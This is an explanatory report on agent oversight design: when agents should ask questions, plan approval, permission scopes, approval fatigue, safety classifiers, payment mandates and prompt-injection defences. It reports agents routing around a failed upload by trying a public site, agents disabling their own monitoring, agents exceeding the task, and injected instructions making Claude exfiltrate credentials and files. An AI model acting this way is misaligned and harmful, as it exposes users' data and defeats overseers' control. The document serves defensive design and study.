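| Situation | w | q | Ask ahead if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user replies after 20 minutes | 20 min | 0 | 7% |
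| The same, but half of early answers go out of date | 20 min | 0.5 | 15% |
| The agent has other work to do while it waits | 0 | 0 | 29% |
| The user is asleep for eight hours | 480 min | 0 | 0.4% |

The agent should ask about taking the shop offline in all of these situations, because that question is almost certain to matter. If one customer list in three contains shared email addresses, it is also worth asking about them before the agent has found any. A question about the wording of an error message might matter one time in fifty, so it can wait unless the owner is about to go to bed.

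A low threshold for asking doesn't justify a long questionnaire. Twenty questions that each have an 8% chance of mattering take 40 minutes to answer and save 43 minutes on average. The questions that turn out not to matter are false alarms, and by the fifteenth question the owner will probably be answering carelessly.

The rule also works only for questions that somebody has thought of. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) tested an agent that turns design decisions into questions for the programmer. Some questions raised useful ideas that participants hadn't considered, while others were irrelevant or too detailed. A subtler risk, according to the paper, is that the agent may never ask the valuable question. Letting programmers add their own decisions partly addressed this.

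### Collecting the remaining questions

The agent can queue questions that arise during the work and ask them together. If three come up in an afternoon, three separate interruptions add up to 3 × 27 = 81 minutes, using the same invented values. Asking all three at once brings the total down to 31 minutes, because the user loses focus once and the agent waits once.

That saving requires the agent to have other work in the meantime. When it has a question, it should mark the steps that depend on the answer and continue with the rest. It should send the batch when it runs out of independent steps, when a deadline approaches, or when the user comes back anyway. *Calm Agent* (2026) notes that grouping questions reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent decision. It suggests keeping questions that can wait quietly available and giving urgent ones a stronger signal. In the shop, the question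 about shared email addresses can wait for hours, but if a half-finished switch prevents customers from paying, the agent should alert the owner immediately.

A user who returns after two hours has forgotten the details. Some participants in the Magentic-UI study ran three tasks at once and struggled to work out what the system had done while they were looking elsewhere. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a design for scientific agents, therefore attaches to each question some choices, a recommendation and the facts behind it. The user can then answer faster and loses less focus.

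Before sending the batch, the agent can also remove unnecessary questions. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing information, penalizes agents for repeating a question, asking about something the task already states, or asking three or more questions that improve the result very little.

### Whether agents ask at the right time

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They removed a piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected work. The agents couldn't ask for it, so the experiment isolates the effect of timing. The table shows how often an agent completed a short task with online tools at least once in three attempts, when the missing information concerned either the goal or the input, such as which data source to use.

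| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent with the wrong goal wastes nearly all its work, so questions about the goal belong at the start. On these figures, most of the benefit of information about inputs had gone by 30% of the way through the work, although Gulati and colleagues conclude that it stays useful until about halfway. In their coding tasks, a missing rule supplied after 90% of the work still raised success from 56% to 68%, which contradicts their claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Each group had only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

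In another 300 sessions, the agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude's 50%, which is far too late for a question about the goal.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that something is missing. Each of its 300 database and coding tasks had three to five gaps, which could be missing information, an ambiguous request or a contradiction. Agents could ask a simulated human, who answered only questions about the gaps. The models solved between 67% and 91% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information from the start, but did much worse when they had to ask for it.

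| Model | Gaps it asked about (database / coding) | Questions that were relevant (database / coding) | Tasks solved (database / coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% | 39% / 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% | 35% / 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% | 17% / 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% | 5% / 2% |

The success rates are low partly by design, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, and training can improve how well models ask questions. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised it slightly for irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with coding.

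One of their experiments comes close to measuring the difference between planned and unplanned events. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Contradictions were the easiest to find in advance, since both conflicting statements were often in the description. Most of the other gaps became apparent only when the agent looked at the data. This favours a planning phase with read access over a list of questions written from the request alone. Similarly, a road-works feed can warn a car of events that its route plan doesn't show. The experiment doesn't show how many gaps an agent would find by reading alone, because in the 61% condition it could also run queries and work on the solution.

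The ask-ahead rule assumes that an agent that doesn't ask now will ask later, so its threshold is too high if agents often fail to notice gaps. Suppose an agent notices 36% of gaps, the best coding result in the table, and otherwise makes a wrong guess that causes two hours of rework. The expected time lost by leaving a question for later then rises from 27 minutes to 86, and the threshold for asking ahead falls from 7% to about 2%.

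Benchmarks don't measure what users do, and the best evidence on that is Anthropic's data from Claude Code. The software company Cosmic reports from this data that, on the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) and users interrupted it in 7.1%. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions.

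| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
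| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent could foresee many of these stops. It can often tell from the task which systems it will need access to, so it could check the passwords at the start. The largest group of interruptions occurred because the agent lacked information that users had, and a good early question might have drawn out some of it.

The data show how often Claude asked, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may have asked at the wrong moments or unnecessarily. Most turns were too short for batching questions to matter, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and the user was probably still watching. Planning ahead helps mainly in long runs like the longest 0.1% of turns, which lasted more than 45 minutes.

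### Approving plausible but wrong plans

All of this assumes that a person reading a plan can tell whether it is good. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested that assumption with 248 people and an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an already old model. Each participant handled six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The researchers varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each action as the assistant carried it out.

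Three of the six plans contained flaws. The table shows how many of the participants who couldn't edit these plans trusted them anyway.

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results when the assistant ran it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Both in one step, so the assistant made only one | 80–89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card bill | At least one step didn't match the right action | 79–89% | 78% |
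| Booking a television repair | At least one step didn't match the right action | 90–97% | 44% |

He and colleagues count everyone who trusted a flawed plan as wrong, which seems harsh for the credit card bill task, where the plan usually worked. The currency exchange result is more worrying. At least four in five people trusted a plan that never worked, probably because it was tidy and mentioned everything they had asked for.

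Letting people edit the plans fixed the currency exchange for only 10 to 13% of participants, and it made the three perfect plans worse on average, so overall plan quality fell slightly. Having people check each action made a statistically significant difference in only one task, a trip to Japan. The plan for that task was correct, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that broke the instructions. It succeeded 6% of the time alone and 23% of the time when people checked its actions.

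The evidence from developers gives little reason to expect that professionals planning their own work would be more careful than these participants, who were paid to do somebody else's errands with an unfamiliar tool. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 130 of 203 developers (64%) often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not significantly less likely to do this, and those who gave their agents more autonomy did it more often. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers also treat the plan as a faithful account of what the agent did and judge the result by it, but an agent can depart from a good plan. In the Magentic-UI study, three of the 12 participants were disappointed that the system hadn't taken up their changes.

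Plan approval works well for collecting preferences but poorly for catching technical errors, for which tests are more suitable. The shop's owner may not notice that step 14 is in the wrong order, but does know whether the shop can close on a Friday evening. He et al. suggest showing, beside each step, the action the agent expects to take. This would have revealed that the agent planned a single transaction when the user had asked for two.

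Irreversible actions need a separate check at the moment they happen, even if the user has approved the plan. Magentic-UI's guard provides one, and according to OpenAI's documentation, Codex always requires approval for calls to outside tools if the tool marks them as destructive. The check must remain even when the user has given the agent standing permission for everything else. People can approve these requests without reading them too, but they are more likely to read them if there are few. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions its models take through its programming interface are irreversible, so checking only those would produce about eight requests per thousand actions.

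Anthropic uses its data to argue against any rule that humans must approve every action. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still supervising. But Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if users find it less tiresome, and the higher interruption rate may just mean that experienced users attempt harder tasks. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents work, and the shop's owner can't interrupt at 3:00 because they are asleep.

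## Permissions granted ahead of time and how they lapse

The shop's owner can't answer a question at 3:00, but can decide before going to bed what the agent may do without asking. Those actions are the agent's permission scope. The agent can take them without waiting for the owner, but the owner has to judge them before anyone knows exactly what they will be.

Such a permission can take four main forms.

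| Form | Fixed in advance | What still triggers a question | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow, ask and deny rules | Which tools and commands may run | A command under an ask rule, or under no rule | The agent usually waits |
| Sandbox | The folders and servers within reach | An attempt to reach anything else | The attempt stays blocked |
| Signed purchase mandate | Amount, seller, items, expiry | A limit that the seller or payment provider can't check | No purchase |
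| Automatic classifier | The criteria for blocking an action | Several blocks in one session | The agent waits, or stops if it is running unattended |

### Rules and sandboxes

An allow rule lets a command run without a question, an ask rule requires approval each time, and a deny rule blocks the command. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a developer's catalogue of the decisions that agent software has to make, Joshi (2026) argues that the software should apply deny rules first, because otherwise an old "always allow" could override a newer ban. Joshi's own program did not always do this.

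A user who clicks "always allow" may be approving one exact command, every command that starts the same way, or a whole tool. Approving only the exact command is safest but leads to the most questions. The software also has to store the permission where the agent can't write, or the agent could widen it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform that guards against this. Its agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because they could otherwise change their own permission settings.

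With a sandbox, the operating system limits what the agent's commands can reach, so nobody has to judge each command. In Claude Code's sandbox, described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), commands may change files in the current project folder and connect to approved servers. If a command tries to go further, the user gets a permission prompt. The sandbox cut these prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. The agent can still ruin any file in the project folder. Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, reduces that risk with a setting that lets the agent change files but not delete them.

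Joshi reports the waiting behaviour of five agent programs, four of which wait for an answer indefinitely. In the shop, a question at 23:30 would hold up the dependent work until 7:00. Refusing automatically after a timeout would let the agent continue, but without the owner's decision. For unattended runs, Joshi recommends immediately refusing any request that would need a person's answer and telling the agent that nobody is there. This is a sensible overnight default because a refusal usually leaves things as they were and the agent can continue with the rest of its work.

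An agent that is refused permission may look for another route. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Joshi therefore wants refusal messages to say who or what refused and, when the rule is firm, to forbid workarounds. It is not yet known whether models obey such messages.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

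In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and partway through replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

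Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but even the fresh testers missed five dangerous commands in six. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers protecting their own files might do better.

The prompts are also part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent run without approvals. In 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A prompt that listed the files about to change would help the user judge the request.

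Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping the review when they were short of time. The paper warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. If so, a tool shouldn't stop requesting approval just because a user has approved twenty requests in a row.

### Classifiers that approve routine actions

Anthropic's auto mode is meant to reduce approval fatigue by having a second model, a classifier, review actions in the user's place. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project run without review. Everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might sway its decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain hostile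 instructions.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it processes the same material again, reasoning step by step. The second pass removes most of the false alarms but also lets through more of the dangerous actions.

| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
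| Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreaching actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

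As with other warnings of rare events, most blocks are probably false alarms, even at a rate of 0.4%. This is tolerable because a block doesn't interrupt the user. The agent gets the reason and tries a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or ends the process if it is running without a user interface.

Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement over running without checks but arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The company recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different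 work.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) described screening by risk as the only approach claimed to offer both few prompts and high security. In May, the paper described this approach as still academic. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode, called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack both products 720 times with hostile instructions hidden in what the agents read. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. With no checks, the rates were 0.09% for the Claude models and 19.03% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would have worked, while the Claude models resisted nearly all attacks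 even without auto mode's classifier. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, and the test is weak evidence about ordinary overreach, where no attacker is involved.

### Signed mandates for purchases

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google created, lets a user authorise a purchase before the agent has found it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes purchases that the user approves directly from those that the agent completes in the user's absence. The second kind works like this:

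1. The agent drafts the limits, such as a maximum amount and a list of sellers.
2. The user approves and signs them on a screen that ordinary software controls, with no language model involved. The signed document is an "open" mandate.
3. The agent later puts together a specific purchase and signs a "closed" mandate for it.
4. The seller checks the purchase against the limits on items and sellers, and the payment provider checks the amount and the payee.

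AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably stop hostile text from redirecting it, so software outside the agent does the checking. In a sample from the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user allows the agent to spend up to $200 at one shop for one hour, and it buys a pair of trainers for $199.

If the seller can't tell whether a purchase meets a limit, it returns an error. AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that the user can then return and approve the exact purchase. If the user doesn't, the agent buys nothing. The protocol is still developing, and Google has contributed it to an industry effort on standards for agents' transactions, announced by the FIDO Alliance (2026).

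### How advance permission fails

Users often grant far broader permissions than they need. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules covered every command, or any program written in Python, which is nearly as broad. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

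A permission that looks narrow can also be too broad. Cowork's sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic concluded that approving a server means approving everything the agent can do there.

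Vague instructions can also widen the scope of a permission. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Conditions can also change between the approval and the action, just as road works can move after a car has received their location. A tool that runs on someone else's server may behave differently a week after the user approved it. Joshi describes a subtler case, in which the software detects any change to an approved settings file but not to the scripts the file names. Checking again just before acting helps. For instance, when Claude is about to run a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the project's current state.

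Several permitted steps can add up to something that nobody approved. If a sandbox forbids reading a password file but allows renaming it, a command can move the file into an open folder and read it there. Similarly, a limit of $200 per purchase allows ten purchases of $200, so AP2 offers a separate limit on total spending. Limits of this kind don't keep an agent to its task, though. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* saw agents do more than they were asked to do while staying within the permitted folders.

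Prompt injection uses hostile text to redirect an agent within its permissions. The text usually arrives in a web page or a file, but in one Anthropic exercise a researcher tricked an employee into pasting it in. It read like ordinary instructions and included a step that sent login credentials to an outside server. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that checks whether the user wanted the action is little help, because the instruction came from the user. Only limits on which files the agent could read and which servers it could contact would have stopped it.

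### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

One defence against prompt injection is to fix the agent's steps before it reads anything but the user's request. A planner lists which tools to use, in what order, and which result goes into which step. Another component then reads the web pages and emails, but it can only fill in blanks, such as a price or a yes or no. If a page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passport somewhere, the instruction has no effect, because the plan has no such step and none can be added. The page can still give a false price, and the agent may act on it.

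Fixing the plan in advance limits an agent in tasks whose steps depend on what it finds. It can't plan how to follow the instructions in a travel office's email before opening the email. It also can't ask ahead of time the questions that come up only once it sees the data, and most questions in the HiL-Bench database tasks were of this kind. Fixed plans therefore probably suit routine errands much better than open-ended work.

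Another design lets the plan change but ties each approval to the exact effects the user saw, so a changed action needs a new approval. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports that agents under this design completed all 97 harmless test tasks, averaging 0.75 prompts per task. However, the approvers were simulated and did not get bored. An attacker who flooded a simulated approver with requests always got one approved when the number of requests was unlimited. With a limit, the attacker still succeeded in 45 to 60% of attempts under most of the designs.

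### A permission to spend $200 on a flight

On Monday evening a traveller finds a $160 flight for Friday. A client still has to confirm the meeting by email, possibly overnight, so the traveller gives an agent permission to buy that ticket for up to $200 as soon as the confirmation arrives.

The $40 margin allows for a small rise in the fare. The other terms should match what the traveller saw, and the agent should check all of them just before paying.

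| Term | Still covered | Voids the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Up to $200, including taxes and one bag | A higher total, or another currency |
| Date | The Friday flight at the time shown | Another day, or a new departure time |
| Seller | The airline itself | Anyone else, even at a lower price |
| Refund terms | A full refund until the day before | A smaller refund, or a shorter period |

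The limit has to apply to the total price, because a $185 fare with a $30 bag comes to $215. It is also the most the traveller can lose if something redirects the agent, which is a reason not to set it at $500 for convenience. The loss stays within the limit only if the agent buys once. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse a mandate unless the seller or the payment provider has rejected the first attempt. But payment providers are allowed but not required to reject duplicates, so the protection depends partly on the agent's own software.

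AP2 can express most of this scope. It can limit the amount and the seller, and its item list could identify the flight. Its date limit could mislead here, because it controls when the agent pays rather than when the traveller flies. Version 0.2 defines no limit for refund terms, although an earlier AP2 mandate had a field that required a refundable purchase. A developer could define a new limit, but a seller whose software didn't recognise it would have to reject the purchase. The question would then go back to the traveller, who may be asleep.

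The expiry time follows from the traveller's deadline. Say the traveller needs a ticket by noon on Wednesday, usually answers messages within two hours, and would take half an hour to book by hand. The permission should lapse at 9:30 on Wednesday, and the agent should immediately report that it has bought nothing. If it lapsed at noon, the traveller would learn of the problem too late to fix it. An earlier expiry would be safer because the terms would have less time to change. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, but the one hour in its sample would be too short for a client who replies overnight.

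### Writing a scope

The owner of the online shop could write a scope for the night's database move in five steps:

1. **List the actions.** Describe them by what they change. The agent may read the old database and write to the new one. It may not delete anything or contact customers. "Run any script" would be too broad, because a script can do all of these things.
2. **Set the limits.** Give a limit for each action and another for the total, so that small steps can't add up. The agent may spend $5 on any one computing job and $20 over the whole night.
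3. **Set the expiry.** Work back from the deadline, leaving time for a human to respond and finish the job. Here the permission ends when the move is complete or at 7:00, when the owner wakes up, whichever comes first.
4. **Name the changes that reopen the question.** These are the facts the owner relied on when agreeing. If the backup fails, or if more than 1% of customers turn out to share an email address, the permission no longer covers the steps that depend on them. The agent has to check these facts just before each of those steps.
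5. **Choose what happens if nobody answers.** In most cases the agent should leave the old database running, finish the work that doesn't depend on the answer, and report in the morning. If the switch is already half done, waiting isn't safe, so the agent should go back to the old database.
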